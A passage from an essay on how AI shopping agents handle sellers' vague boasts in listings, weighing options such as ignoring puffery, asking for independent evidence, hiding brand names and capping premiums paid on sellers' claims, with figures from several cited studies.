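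| Ask for evidence | Whichever pair does better in independent tests, or the boastful pair if there are none | "I found no independent test of either pair. You can return this one within 60 days if you dislike the sound." |

Ignoring the boast costs the user almost nothing here and lets the agent give an explanation the user can check. Penalizing it gives the user a worse deal for a reason many people would find strange. In the earlier example of 200 sellers, a penalty would affect more good sellers than poor ones. Even in the one version that justified a penalty, the boast lowered the chance of a good product by only one percentage point, which is worth 20 cents if good headphones are worth $20 more than poor ones.

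Asking for evidence is better than either when the user cares a lot about sound and reviews exist. But the agent has to look for tests of both pairs. If it searches only when it sees a boast, only the boastful seller gets a chance to prove its quality, so boasting still gives a seller an advantage. If the agent finds no tests, it makes sense to give the boast no weight.

The customer count doesn't affect the choice, because both listings have it. If the agent mentions the count, it should say that the sellers report 10,000 customers, since it hasn't seen their orders.

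### Taste, brands and small sellers

Sales language sometimes contains what a user wants to know. A filter that kept only measurements would remove "warm, bass-heavy sound," which is useful to someone who likes bass. Models may already pay too little attention to taste. In the study by Shimizu and colleagues, models bought the product in 89 percent of cases where the information indicated that it was a poor match for the user's taste.

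A rewriting model should separate description from ranking. It can keep "bass-heavy" and replace "world-class sound" with a note that the seller emphasises sound. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model, buyers take a boast as a hint about the product's relative strengths, and the note preserves that hint. The rewriting model will make mistakes. For example, a filter that went by tone would delete a term like "Ultrafast", which had a definite meaning in the Irish broadband experiment.

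Another worry is that an agent without boasts to rely on will choose the famous brand. Chu and Hou's models did that when every product had the same specifications. Across a wider set of their tests, price, ratings and review counts explained 82 percent of the variation in rankings, and brand only 1 percent. But brand mattered more than this average suggests among products with middling specifications, where the known brand had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten and unknown brands 5.6.

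Giving weight to puffery wouldn't help unknown brands much, since vague claims usually failed against a familiar name and every rival can copy them. Hiding brand names during the first comparison and settling any remaining ties at random would make more sense. The agent could then restore the names to check warranties and the seller's record. Hiding names would lose some information, because a well-known maker may be more reliable. Chu and Hou didn't test this approach, but they do suggest that platforms reserve some visibility for products without optimised descriptions.

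Small sellers have a stronger complaint about penalties. A company with good headphones may write "world-class" because everyone else does, and may not be able to afford a laboratory test. In a marketplace with a million honest listings, even the 1.2 percent error rate in the study by Yu and colleagues would send 12,000 of them to the bottom.

This is a good reason not to penalise ordinary boasts. If a platform demotes listings for more elaborate manipulation, it should record the reason so the seller can appeal, which the system by Yu and colleagues allows. An agent that asks for evidence should also accept kinds small companies can afford, such as a generous return policy or sales that the marketplace has verified.

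The hardest objection to answer is that puffery is the wrong target, since GPT-4o would pay far more for products described with specific sales claims than for those described with vague praise. If agents ignored only the praise, sellers would also have a reason to replace "world-class" with an invented number. The invented number would at least expose them to liability, but that may not deter an anonymous seller.

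A broader rule would cover every claim in a listing and limit how much extra the agent will pay on the seller's word alone. With a limit of 2 percent, a false claim could make the agent pay at most $1.58 extra for $79 headphones. The claim could still decide which of two equally priced pairs the agent bought, so the agent would need to check it or ask the user when the difference mattered. The rule would also hurt honest sellers, because a company whose battery really lasts longer couldn't charge agents much more for it until an independent tester had confirmed the battery life.
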